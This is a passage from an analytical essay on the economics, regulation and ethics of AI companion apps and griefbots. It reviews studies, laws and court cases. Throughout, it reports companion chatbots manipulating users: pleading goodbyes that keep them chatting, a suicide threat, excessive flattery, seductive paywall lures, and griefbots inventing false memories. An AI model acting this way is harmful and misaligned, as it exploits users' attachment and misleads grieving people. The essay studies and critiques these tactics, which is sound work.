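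Flourish belongs to a public benefit corporation, a company legally committed to a public purpose as well as to profit. The app had no premium extras and was designed for mental health, and either fact could explain why it let users leave without pressing them to stay. Flourish does show that a companion app can work this way, and a law could require the same of every app without changing how any of them charges.

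Most users don't say goodbye. Between 12% and 23% of conversations contained a goodbye in three other datasets, which came from Flourish, an older chatbot called Cleverbot and a laboratory study. If the five commercial apps are similar, roughly 4% to 9% of their conversations would contain a manipulative reply. The share would be higher for heavy users, because more than half of the longest conversations contained a goodbye.

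The tactics keep people in the conversation for a while after they say goodbye. In an experiment with 1,161 American adults, people who got a polite reply to their goodbye stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.2 messages. Those told that the companion had one more thing to say stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Curiosity explained much of the effect and enjoyment explained none of it. Anger explained some of the response to the more demanding replies. In a sample of people who kept writing, three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

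In a later experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that the same tactics made people more inclined to quit the app and speak badly of it. A firm could lose a customer by keeping them in a chat for another minute, which is a reason to doubt that it always plans these replies for profit. A model trained on human writing may have learned needy goodbyes from fiction, although a firm that notices them and does nothing is still responsible.

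### Paywalls in the middle of a relationship

Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, 13 of whom shared extracts from their chats. The companions asked for reassurance, pushed the relationship forward and ended nearly every message with a question. One woman's companion threatened suicide if she left. Chen and Hiniker see these behaviours as dark patterns that exploit people's urge to look after a relationship.

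The researchers' own examples make it harder to attribute the companions' behaviour to the profit motive. The companion that threatened suicide was a Character.AI character that a user had based on a mentally ill figure from a book. Several participants were in relationships with general assistants, whose owners don't mainly sell romance. When one man told his ChatGPT companion that he was tired of studying, it asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved.

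Another participant's account does connect the behaviour to money. Her AI boyfriend would get angry and block her, and she would use up her free daily messages trying to win him back, after which she had to pay. The blurred selfie that Replika offered Claire Boine after sixteen messages is also tied to money, because Replika had a reason to lock the picture only if it had a subscription to sell. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) reports that Replika reviewers suspected its seductive messages were meant to lure them to the premium plan.

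A companion without a paid tier might still flatter its users and beg them to stay, but its owner would gain nothing by locking a picture behind a paywall. Such paywalls are the clearest examples of harm that depends on charging users. The evidence consists of individual accounts, so nobody knows how many users encounter these paywalls, or whether the firm planned the quarrel or only profited from it.

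### A fair test of the revenue model

To measure how the revenue model affects users, researchers would have to give similar people the same companion and vary only the revenue model. They could randomly assign users to a subscription version, a version with advertising or a free version provided by a charity. But if the software were identical, this would show only how paying or seeing advertisements affects people. Critics are more worried that the owner will redesign the companion to earn more, which this experiment would not test.

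In a better trial, researchers would give three teams the same model and reward one team for renewed subscriptions, one for advertisements shown and one for users' well-being. After the teams had spent some months adjusting their versions, the researchers would randomly assign each user to a version and follow them for a year, recording their loneliness, spending and time with other people.

Such a trial would need about 1,570 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two groups, by the usual formula, 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.1². Three groups would need about 4,700 people in total. If the same proportion dropped out as in Zhang's study, the researchers would have to recruit about 12,700.

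No published trial seems to have compared how AI companions affect their users under different ways of earning money. *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026) compares free, ad-supported and subscription versions of AI services, but it measures how engaged people are and whether they would upgrade. It finds that the ad-supported version appeals to people as a compromise between the other two, but a service that people prefer may still be bad for them.

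Economic theory doesn't settle the matter either. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (2026) models a firm that answers questions with AI and chooses between advertising and subscriptions. Heavy advertising brings in more money now but makes the service worse, so fewer users stay and subscribe. A firm planning for the long term should thus show fewer advertisements. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) adds that such a firm has to choose its quality, advertising and subscription price together, because each affects what the others earn. A ban on advertising could therefore change the subscription price and the quality of the free version.

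Neither model is about companions, where the reason people stay matters more. Planning for the long term improves a search engine but could make a companion worse. A firm that wants users to return next year has a motive to treat them well if they are free to leave, but if dependence keeps them there, it has a motive to make them dependent.

Character.AI introduced advertising in mid-2025, during the period that Zhang and colleagues studied. If it had done so in some countries several months before others, researchers could have compared users in the two groups, which would have been a cheaper way to test the effect of advertising. A regulator could ask the next firm to introduce its advertisements that way.

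### The Replika withdrawal

Luka's removal of erotic role-play from its app Replika shows what a sudden ban might do. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. It gave Luka 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue. Luka tightened its age checks and removed the feature in every country, so companions that had flirted the day before now answered, "let's change the subject".

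The feature was part of a subscription that cost $19.99 a month or $299.99 for life. Roughly half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship with their companion. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that some users described their companions as "lobotomized" and themselves as "heartbroken" or "sexually rejected". Some said they had thought about suicide. People who had never paid also complained that their companions' personalities seemed to have changed, so attachment didn't depend on paying.

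*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) draws on 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the update to 141 after it, while positive posts rose from 24 to 60. The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points. It had fallen by one point over the same weeks of 2022, so a seasonal pattern can't explain the rise.

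Posts about mental health rose from 0.13% of the total to 0.65%, according to *Alignment Is Not Enough*. If those percentages refer to the same posts, the count rose from about 4 to about 63. The rate rose fivefold, but from a very small number. The posts also came from people who cared enough to write on a forum, and some of the anger was about losing something they had paid for.

De Freitas and colleagues also asked 120 Replika users how much they would mourn if various things ceased to exist. On a 100-point scale, Replika scored 64, a pet 75 and a favourite brand 47. The researchers recruited these users through Replika's forums, so the users were probably more devoted than most.

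People can grieve for a lost companion whether or not it was good for them, since smokers suffer when they stop and so do people who lose a friend. A ban would cause this suffering either way, but in the invented example of the app with 1,000 subscribers, the only loss counted from a ban was the ordinary users' gains. If each of the 900 ordinary users also suffered a loss worth $50 when the app closed, the ban would cost another $45,000. In the version where nobody moves to another supplier, the ban saves $6,500 a month compared with doing nothing, so it would take about seven months to make up for that.

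A slower withdrawal would probably hurt users less. On 24 March, seven weeks after the Italian order, Luka let people who had joined before February go back to the old version. A law could do something similar from the start by closing a service to new customers while letting existing ones keep it for a time. It could also require the firm to give users their companion's settings and past conversations. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) found that when an update disrupts a companion, some people rebuild it on another platform. Making that easier would undo part of the ban's benefit for users who would have been better off without a companion.

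## Which companion and therapy chatbots are already prohibited, and for whom?

Lawmakers have concentrated on chatbots that act as therapists and chatbots that befriend children. Adults can still buy an AI companion in New York, California or Italy. By July 2026, twelve US states had passed some kind of chatbot safety law (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). The table lists the main rules from three of those states and an Italian case against Replika.

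| Rule | What it forbids | Whom it protects | Enforcement | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois therapy law | Offering AI as a therapist | Everyone | State regulator; up to $10,000 per violation | August 2025 |
| California's SB 243 | Running a companion without a suicide protocol, or misleading users into thinking it is human | Everyone, with extra rules for known minors | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | January 2026 |
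| New York's S9051B | Twelve features, most of them forms of simulated friendship | Minors, and anyone whose age the firm hasn't checked | Attorney general; up to $25,000 per violation | 1 January 2027 |
| California's SB 1119 | Manipulative behaviour towards children, some advertising to them and the sale of their data | Minors, or all users if the firm doesn't check ages | Public prosecutors, and children who suffer actual harm | Mostly 1 July 2027 |
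| Italy's case against Replika | Using Italians' data without a lawful basis | All Italian users | Data protection authority; €5 million fine | Order in 2023, fine in 2025 |

### Therapy

Illinois bans anyone from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for scheduling and notes, but they may not let it treat their clients or make decisions about treatment. The ban covers free services, including those offered by charities, as well as paid ones.

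The ban exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy. A companion chatbot that comforts a sad user may fall outside the ban if the firm never calls the service treatment. *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) cites a study by the research organisation RAND in which 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for advice or help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed.

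Other states have narrower rules. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that Nevada forbids using AI for certain kinds of mental health care, while Utah requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they aren't human. Utah also restricts how firms make money from these chatbots. They can't sell what users confide or use it to choose which advertisements users see, and this ban protects adults as well as children.

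California's SB 1119 restricts AI therapy only for children. A chatbot may not try to diagnose or treat a child unless its maker designed it for that purpose and federal regulators oversee it as a medical device. A developer with good trial results could therefore reach patients in California, whereas the Illinois ban has no exception for chatbots shown to be effective.

### New York bans simulated friendship

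The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October, forbids twelve "unsafe AI companion features" for minors, most of which concern the chatbot's relationship with the user. A chatbot may not suggest that it is human, alive or able to feel emotions, or that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user. It may not offer personal opinions, make emotional appeals, flatter the user or ask unprompted questions about their feelings. It may not use personal matters the user disclosed more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. The law also forbids deceiving minors about whether the chatbot is a machine, and it lets the attorney general prohibit other features that simulate companionship.

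The remaining four features are less controversial: encouraging self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse; encouraging secrecy or isolation; putting engagement ahead of safety; and producing sexual content.

New York's law requires a firm to use an approved method to establish that a user isn't a minor before offering any of the twelve features. The user's own word isn't enough. The firm may then sell an adult a simulated girlfriend that flatters him, remembers his birthday and claims to love him, at any price. It may also sell a minor a chatbot without the twelve features, because none of them involves payment. The law bans simulated friendship for minors whether the companion is free or paid.

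The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, so 212 violations could cost as much as Character.AI took in during August 2026. The attorney general can also ask a court to make the firm hand over its profits and destroy unlawfully obtained data, along with any algorithm trained on it. Destruction could hurt the firm more than the fine, because companion firms commonly train their models on what users disclose. But it applies only to data obtained unlawfully, so flattering a child wouldn't by itself put the model at risk. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) found nothing in the bill that would let users sue.

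The bill sets a starting date of 1 January 2027, and LaCasse, Yanes and Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, report the same date. Bot Mutiny saw a news report that gave 1 June 2027 and could not reconcile it with the bill. The governor issued an approval memo, and New York governors sometimes sign a bill on the understanding that legislators will amend it later, so the date could still change. Firms still have to plan for January.

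The new law probably covers general assistants as well as companion apps. *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*, published by JD Supra, explains that New York's 2025 companion law exempted systems used primarily for research, technical help or efficiency. The new law exempts such systems only if they can't respond on any other topic. There is good reason to cover general assistants, since Kirk's British survey found that most people who turned to AI for company used one, but a law this wide also restricts conversations that nobody was worried about.

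*New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) repeats two examples from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. In the first, a child mentions a peanut allergy and the next day asks about a chocolate bar that contains peanuts. The chatbot may not be allowed to use what it learned the day before to warn her. In the second, a child confides in a chatbot, and it replies that it is proud of her for doing so. A court might see that reply as ordinary kindness or as illegal flattery. It is also unclear whether a single such reply would be a violation.

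Business groups object that firms will respond by withdrawing useful products. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, written about an earlier version of the bill, argues that this would most hurt poorer students who use AI in place of a private tutor. The Council speaks for employers who would bear the cost, but the peanut example suggests the worry has some basis.

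### California also regulates the money

California's SB 243 requires firms to tell users that a companion is artificial if a reasonable person might be misled, and to maintain a protocol for conversations about suicide. If a firm knows a user is a minor, it must also try to prevent sexual content and remind the user every three hours to take a break. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* says injured users can recover actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

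*Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) describes how SB 1119, signed on 10 September 2026, replaces those rules for minors. The law is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 and whose parents have sued OpenAI. Firms that admit children must assess the risks before they release a new or substantially changed chatbot. They must also pay for an independent audit by 2029 and every two years after that, and the lead auditor certifies the results under penalty of perjury.

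The enacted text, published by CalMatters (2026), sets defaults that only a parent can change. These turn off push notifications and memory between conversations, and limit a child to one hour per session and two hours a day. Character.AI reported that its users averaged two hours a day. Firms must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to have emotions, praising the child excessively or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support.

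Much of this resembles New York's list, but California also restricts how firms earn money. Firms must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot asking a child for gifts or purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship". Such requests resemble the paywalls that exploit attachment, which were the clearest examples of harm from charging. Firms also may not sell personal information collected from a child through the chatbot, or use what the child confides to target advertising.

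Firms may still show children labelled advertisements based on their age, rough location or device, or on products they show an interest in during the session. A girl who mentions wanting new trainers may therefore see an advertisement for them, but the firm may not use the remark to build a profile of her. Advertising still gives the firm a reason to keep her talking until she reaches the time limit.

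The ban on selling children's data begins on 1 July 2027, too late to cover the proposed sale of Character.AI's chat logs. The timetable also seems to leave a six-month gap in protections for children. SB 1119 deletes the old rules for minors when it takes effect on 1 January, but most of the new ones don't start until July. Until then, children would have little beyond the protections that SB 243 gives everyone.

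CalMatters reported that OpenAI supported SB 1119, which the governor signed. OpenAI's support is weak evidence of how strict the law is, because a large company can afford audits more easily than a small rival. California also imposed a four-year moratorium on AI chatbot toys for children under 16, which goes further than any of the state's rules for apps.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, in 2025 because he feared it would stop minors using chatbots altogether. Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, a tracker of state bills, also records a veto in Arizona in 2026.

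### Italy and China

Italy acted against Replika under data protection law, without a statute on companions. The regulator's 2023 order led Luka, the company behind Replika, to remove erotic role-play. After further investigation, the regulator fined Luka €5 million in 2025. It found that Luka had no valid legal basis for using people's data and had failed to check ages, even though it claimed to exclude minors. Data protection law let the regulator act within weeks of press reports, but it addresses users' attachment to chatbots only indirectly, so a firm with a lawful basis for using data and a good age check could still sell a very clingy companion.

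China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services in December 2025. The draft required a guardian's consent before a minor could use a service for emotional companionship, and it let guardians limit time and block spending. For users of all ages, it required firms to suggest a pause after two hours of continuous use and barred them from obstructing anyone who wanted to leave. Firms also could not make dependence or the replacement of human contact a design goal. A separate provision restricted simulated relatives. Most of the manipulative goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues recorded would probably have broken the rule about leaving.

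### What Congress has considered

The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, is the strictest proposal in Congress. It would bar minors from AI companions entirely, whereas New York bars them from only some features. Every chatbot user would have to prove their age, and a firm whose chatbot encouraged minors towards sexual conduct or suicide could be fined $100,000.

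The House of Representatives passed a milder package, the KIDS Act, by 267 votes to 117 on 29 June 2026. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reports that it would require parental controls for chatbots and let states keep stricter laws. *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the House left out a "duty of care", a legal obligation on platforms to prevent harm, which many senators consider essential. In August, a Senate committee advanced four bills of its own on addictive design and chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators had called the House package "toothless".

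None of these bills had become law when Hochul signed New York's in late October. Levy reports that eight states had sued OpenAI earlier that month under existing consumer protection laws, alleging that its chatbot hurt children and deceived adults.

### When is a chatbot's reply speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits how American legislatures can regulate speech. A chatbot has no rights of its own, but the people who make and use it do. The firm may claim that designing a companion is a form of expression. Someone who writes a character for Character.AI resembles a novelist. Users have a right to receive speech even if nobody else in the exchange has a right to produce it.

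A federal judge in Florida considered these claims in a lawsuit by a teenager's mother against Character.AI. In May 2025, the judge declined to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech, but she allowed the company to rely on its users' rights. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court decided the question.

In a 2024 case about social media, Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that an algorithm might have less First Amendment protection if it made its own judgements than if it carried out a person's. By that reasoning, a firm that instructs its companion chatbot to be affectionate would have a stronger claim to protection than one whose chatbot became affectionate through training on users' ratings.

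If the replies are speech, a law that restricts them because of what they express usually has to survive strict scrutiny, which means the state must show that it has a compelling reason and that the law restricts no more speech than necessary. New York's ban on personal opinions looks vulnerable, since opinions are at the centre of what the First Amendment protects. The ban on sexual content for minors is much more likely to survive, because since 1968 the Supreme Court has allowed states to keep sexual material from children. A ban on pretending to be human falls between the two. States may forbid sellers to mislead customers, but a character in a story can claim to be human without misleading anyone.

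The closest precedent is *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. California's studies found correlations between violent games and aggression, but the Court wanted proof of cause. The evidence on companion chatbots has the same weakness. Zhang's study of Character.AI users found correlations, and the larger randomised trials of companionship involved adults. A good trial with teenagers would therefore matter to courts as well as legislators, but researchers could hardly assign children to a product they suspected of causing serious harm.

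A state that let people give away AI companions but not charge for them could still face a free speech objection. In 1991 the US Supreme Court struck down a New York law that took criminals' earnings from books about their crimes, because removing the financial reward burdened speech. Rules about deceptive sales tactics or unlabelled advertisements are easier to defend, since commercial speech has weaker protection and misleading commercial speech has none. Courts are less certain to uphold restrictions on data. In 2011 the Court rejected a Vermont law that stopped drug companies using pharmacy records for marketing, partly because other people could still use the same records.

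Therapy raises a further difficulty because nearly all of it is talking. In 2018 the Court refused to treat professionals' speech as a separate category with less protection, but accepted that states may regulate professional conduct that involves speech. Illinois can argue that it is licensing a form of treatment, while a firm could reply that its chatbot only exchanges words with willing users.

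### How courts treat age checks

Age checks also affect adults, who must identify themselves before they can read or say something lawful. The Supreme Court used to be suspicious of such rules online. But in June 2025 it upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to verify ages, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*. The majority applied a more lenient test than strict scrutiny, reasoning that states may keep this material from minors and that checking ages is an ordinary way to do so.

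It isn't clear that the reasoning covers companion chatbots. Minors have no right to obtain pornography but do have a right to most other speech, and no court has treated friendly conversation as equivalent to pornography. In August 2025, the Supreme Court let a Mississippi law on age checks for social media take effect while a challenge continued, but Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional. A companion law that required age checks only for sexual role-play would be easier to defend in court than New York's, which requires them before a chatbot may offer an opinion.

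### Why eighteen?

One argument for an age limit is that a child who has never had a serious relationship is poorly placed to judge a simulated one. Even Mill exempted children from his objection to paternalism. A second argument is that parents are responsible for their children but can't supervise a private chat they don't know about.

None of this shows that the limit should be exactly 18, since some 15-year-olds are more sensible than some 30-year-olds. But a regulator that tried to assess each person's maturity would need to know far more about them than their age, and would still make mistakes. A fixed age is crude but predictable, which is why the law uses one for contracts and voting.

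The law doesn't have to set a single age limit. California lets parents shut off access completely only for children under 16, and its rules on some stored conversations are looser from that age. Its system for app stores groups users as under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, and adult. A graded rule fits the evidence on agency better than New York's, which applies the same twelve prohibitions to a seven-year-old and a student about to start university.

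Prohibitions that apply only to minors leave adults unprotected. Replika sent its blurred selfie to an adult researcher, and the experiments on manipulative goodbyes and warm models found their effects in adults. A 75-year-old widower who talks to nobody else may depend on a companion chatbot more than a popular 16-year-old girl does, but New York's twelve prohibitions stop protecting him once he proves his age.

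Age checks also reduce adults' privacy. Minors held about a tenth of the American accounts in the Character.AI sale, so checking every account would have covered roughly nine adults for each child found. Some people would not have signed up if they had to show a passport before discussing their marriage or sexuality. If a firm kept the passport with the chats, a later buyer could identify the person behind each conversation.

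Legislators have tried to limit this risk. New York makes firms delete the information immediately in most cases and offer at least one age-check method that either doesn't need government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the firm. In California, a phone's operating system can give the app an age bracket without a name, but a person who uses a web browser may need a face scan or identity document. Adults lose some privacy to such checks even if the checks fail to keep determined teenagers out.

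California also lets a firm skip age checks if it treats every user as a child. Adults would then get a companion with no lasting memory and a limit of two hours a day, which would make it nearly useless to them. By contrast, adults would lose almost nothing from a ban on purchases presented as necessary to keep a relationship, and a legislature could apply that ban to all users without checking anyone's age.

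## Should simulations of dead people be sold?

A ban on purchases presented as necessary to keep a relationship would matter a great deal to a widow whose chatbot imitates her husband. She can't find another version of him elsewhere, whereas someone who loses an ordinary companion chatbot may grow fond of another. Her husband may also never have agreed to being imitated.

### How firms make and sell griefbots

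The simplest way to make a griefbot is to put a description of the person, with some of their favourite phrases, into the instructions of a general language model. A firm can also let the model look up the person's old messages before it replies, train it further on those messages, or add a copy of the person's voice. Users then correct the result. For example, *Remember You* (Li and Lan, 2026) describes a Chinese woman who told the simulation of her father, "Dad, you never used to talk to me this way."

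Other products mostly replay what somebody recorded. HereAfter AI interviews people while they are alive, and their families can later ask questions and hear answers in the recorded voice. *Generative Ghosts* (Morris and Brubaker, 2024) describes systems that make new statements in the dead person's character, and envisages people creating their own as part of planning for death. Nobody can approve in advance what a generative griefbot will say, the way they can choose every word of a recording.

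Prices vary widely. Project December, an American site, has charged $10 for a text conversation of limited length. HereAfter AI's plans started at about $4 a month in 2023. That year, the Chinese firm Super Brain charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) for a basic avatar.

Few of these businesses have lasted or grown large. *The Political Economy of Death in the Age of Information* (Öhman and Floridi) mentions an early one, Virtual Eternity, which closed after attracting only about 10,000 users. StoryFile, which recorded video interviews for relatives to question, filed for bankruptcy protection in 2024. Small firms also tend to rent their language models from larger ones. According to *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska, 2024), OpenAI reportedly cut off Project December's access to GPT-3 for breaking its safety rules, and the site had to suspend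 its service until it had its own technology.

Demand is limited too. Most Canadians in one survey said they wouldn't turn to a griefbot after losing a partner (Beauchemin, *AI ghosts are a 'tool of our age.'*, 2026). Those who do want one can often make it themselves. Of the 26 users Li and Lan interviewed, 20 had used a general assistant, most often ByteDance's Doubao. Marketplace's *Talking with AI ghosts of loved ones* (2026) describes a growing market, but people can use griefbots more without paying the firms that sell them. Subscribers may also stop paying once a griefbot has helped them feel better.

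### Four people with separate claims

Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska distinguish the person whose data trains the bot, the person who holds that data after the death, and the person who talks to the bot. A widow who uploads her husband's messages has both of the last two roles. Relatives who never agreed to the simulation are a fourth party.

The dead man has a claim over his secrets, his reputation and what others say in his name. His heir has a claim to use messages that he sent to her, just as she might reread his letters, but a weaker claim to use his emails to his sister. The mourner has a claim to comfort, to honest information about the product and to a way to stop using it. The relatives have a claim to be left alone. For example, a son who never reconciled with his father might hear from his mother that the simulation of his father has forgiven him. The product would then have intervened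 in the son's family even though he didn't buy it.

The law can follow a clear refusal that someone made before they died without deciding whether the dead can be harmed. One view is that people have interests that outlast them, which is why it seems wrong to publish a secret that someone kept all their life. A sceptic may reply that only the living can be harmed, and that we keep promises to the dead to reassure people who will die later. Both views support following the refusal.

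Most people die without having said anything about griefbots, which makes their cases harder to decide. Öhman and Floridi cite a study in which a majority of internet users wanted their data destroyed after they died. Eriksson's survey also found that Americans disliked the idea of leaving an AI version of themselves. These findings count against assuming that a person who said nothing would have agreed. But neither study covered whether people would let a spouse make a private simulation, and many who distrust a company might be happy to let their spouse decide.

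Even a signed consent form can leave it unclear what the person agreed to. Öhman and Floridi point out in *An Ethical Framework for the Digital Afterlife Industry* that within five years of a user's death, the firm may have turned the bot into something far more sophisticated and commercial. The permission needed should therefore depend on how the bot is used. A private bot made from messages a widow received needs less permission than a public one, and a bot that recommends products in her dead husband's voice should need his explicit agreement to that use.

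### The museum, the grandmother and the medical device

Öhman and Floridi argue for treating digital remains much as museums treat human ones.

1. People's data is part of who they are, and so resembles a body more than a possession.
2. A dead body deserves dignity even though the person can't know how anyone treats it.
3. Firms earn more when people interact more with the dead, so they have a reason to change how the dead behave.
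4. So the law or the industry should limit what firms do with digital remains, as the museums' code of ethics limits what curators do with bodies.

The paper's example for the third step is Eter9, a social network whose AI agents keep posting after their users die. The agents seek out new contacts because contacts are valuable to the site, so a shy person's agent becomes more sociable than that person was. For the fourth step, the paper notes that no museum puts a Santa hat on Ötzi, the 5,000-year-old man found frozen in the Alps, to attract visitors at Christmas.

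This argument allows some payment. Museums sell tickets and replicas, and Öhman and Floridi object only to using remains *solely* as a means to an end such as profit. They would require firms to tell people how their data may appear after death, to keep the bot close to the one the person signed up for, and to accept only data that belongs to the person uploading it. The last condition rules out bots of dead relatives and friends, which are most of what mourners want.

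Öhman and Floridi's comparison with museums is weakest on relatives. They chose museums because ancient remains deserve respect even when no descendants are left to be upset. The person a griefbot imitates nearly always has close relatives, and one of them is usually the customer. A griefbot also invents remarks in a dead person's voice, which is more like forging a letter than displaying a body.

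Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska think a ban on simulating dead relatives is unworkable, partly because firms would struggle to verify consent. They use three invented products to illustrate other risks.

In the first example, Bianca can't afford €50 a month for a simulation of her grandmother, so she uses the free version with advertisements. One evening she is cooking her grandmother's carbonara when the bot advises her to order it from a delivery service. She feels she has disrespected her grandmother, but the app has no way to delete the bot.

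The second is for bereaved children. A dying mother trains a bot for her eight-year-old son, and after the funeral it tells him that Mom will always be there and begins to describe meeting him in person. In the third, a dying man, Henry, secretly prepays for a bot of himself to run for twenty years. His son ignores it and gets a stream of reminders. His daughter finds it comforting at first and then exhausting, but the firm refuses to switch it off because its contract was with Henry.

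The proposed remedies include questions that prompt the uploader to consider what the dead person would have wanted, warnings about risks, an adults-only rule and a respectful procedure for retiring bots. Another is mutual consent, which requires both the person imitated and the person who will use the bot to agree. The scenarios are fictional, so they aren't evidence of how common such problems are, but each describes something a firm could do with existing technology.

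*The Ethics of 'Deathbots'* (Lindemann, 2022) focuses on the mourner rather than the dead. Lindemann thinks a bot can interfere with how grief develops over time and make users dependent, which leaves them open to hidden advertising. But bots might help people whose grief is severe and prolonged. Lindemann therefore wants the law to treat them as medical devices, so that firms would have to show that the bots are safe and useful. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska call this too restrictive, and also too narrow because it covers only bots meant to help with grief. It would not cover a bot for someone like Bianca, who lost her grandmother seven years ago and merely misses her. A firm could also avoid the rule by selling the same product as entertainment, much as companion firms can avoid Illinois's therapy ban by not calling their service treatment.

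Figueroa calls the whole companion business "affection as a service" and regards griefbots as a specialised part of it. His proposed ban on undisclosed advertising would cover the carbonara recommendation if the firm hid that somebody had paid for it. But Bianca knew about the advertisements, and the bot still upset her.

These writers largely agree that advertising through simulations of the dead is dangerous, but they disagree about subscriptions. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska don't object to a monthly fee in itself. Lindemann's proposal to classify the simulations as medical devices would also allow one, since companies sell medical devices. Fabry is more troubled by subscriptions in *Chatting with the Dead* (2024), because they make the length and quality of a mourner's conversations depend on what the mourner can pay. Fabry also asks whether society wants to trade experiences of loss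 at all.

### Would the rule for organs fit?

A simple argument for a sale ban compares simulations of dead people to organs. People may donate a kidney but not sell one, so perhaps a family may accept a simulation of a dead relative's voice as a gift but not buy it.

Most of the reasons for banning organ sales don't apply to simulations of dead people. The ban protects poor people from selling something they need to stay healthy, but dead people no longer need the messages used to simulate them. A free market in organs would favour the rich because each organ can go to only one patient, whereas any number of relatives can use copies of the same data. Respect for the dead is relevant to both, but organ law protects it mainly by requiring consent.

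The organ rule is also too narrow to support this argument. It bans payment for the organ itself, while surgeons and hospitals still charge for the transplant. Similarly, undertakers charge for burials even though nobody may sell a corpse, and some firms sell families the service of turning ashes into diamonds. Under the same principle, a firm couldn't pay a son for his father's messages or sell them to another company, but it could charge the widow to build and run the bot.

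Organ donation law gives relatives more power than Öhman and Floridi would. In the United States, the family can usually donate the organs of someone who left no instructions, but they can't override a refusal. The same rule for griefbots would let a widow authorise a private simulation of her husband unless he had refused.

### What bereaved users report

The evidence comes mostly from small interview studies. In *Designing Conversations with the Dead*, Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026) had 16 bereaved people talk for about 20 minutes to each of two bots based on the same person. One spoke as the dead person ("I love tulips") and the other spoke about them in the third person. A researcher passed the messages to GPT-4 and lightly edited its replies, so each answer took over a minute.

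Participants preferred the first-person bot because it felt more immediate, but they worried about relying on it too much. Many still talked to the third-person bot as if it were their relative, so a law that made griefbots speak in the third person might achieve little. Participants also cared more about whether a reply felt right than whether it was accurate, so a firm that gave customers what they wanted would have little reason to stop its bot from inventing convincing details.

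Li and Lan's 26 interviewees had used griefbots for between one month and two years. Most said the bots brought relief. One woman felt guilty for having thought that her suffering grandmother might be better off dead, and the simulation seemed to forgive her. Another called her griefbot a crutch. Several worried about dependence, and the bot's mistakes sometimes reminded them that they were talking to a bot.

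Their memories also changed. A woman who used to find her father stern said she was gradually forgetting that side of him because she didn't want him to be like that. Another showed her simulated grandmother an old photograph. The bot replied that it had been windy that day, and that she had refused to wear her scarf and wrapped it round her grandmother's neck. The woman couldn't tell whether she had forgotten this or the bot had made it up. SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026) reports that the Oxford philosopher Helena Ward calls this problem "mnemonic distortion". The woman with the photograph was using Doubao, a general-purpose chatbot, so a ban on selling griefbots wouldn't have prevented her confusion.

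Neither study can show whether griefbots help people recover. Li and Lan recruited people from online forums about digital mourning and interviewed only those who had used a bot for at least a month, which would exclude anyone who hated it and soon stopped. Manning's participants had one session each, and only two had lost the person less than a year before. Just one of the 42 people in the two studies had lost a romantic partner, so there is almost no evidence about widows.

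A study of griefbots needs a comparison group because some people suffer prolonged grief without using a bot. *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support* cites research putting the rate of prolonged grief disorder at about 9.8% after natural deaths and 49% after unnatural ones, such as accidents and suicides. If 10% of griefbot users whose relatives died naturally had the disorder, that would be about the usual rate. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 630 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 9.8% to 15%. Researchers could recruit people who already wanted a griefbot and make half of them wait a year, so that they wouldn't have to press anyone to use one.

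### What the law says about consent

Hollanek described the industry as largely unregulated (Polskie Radio, 2025). Laws about likeness and data apply to parts of it, but most protect the family from outsiders and do not protect the dead person from the family.

In the United States, the rules vary by state. California protects a dead person's voice and likeness for 70 years, but only if they had commercial value when the person died or because of the death. Since 2025, it has also required permission to use digital replicas of such people in films and sound recordings. These protections do little for the families of people who weren't famous. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 covers everyone and can make a firm liable for offering a tool whose main purpose is to copy a particular person's voice or likeness without authorisation.

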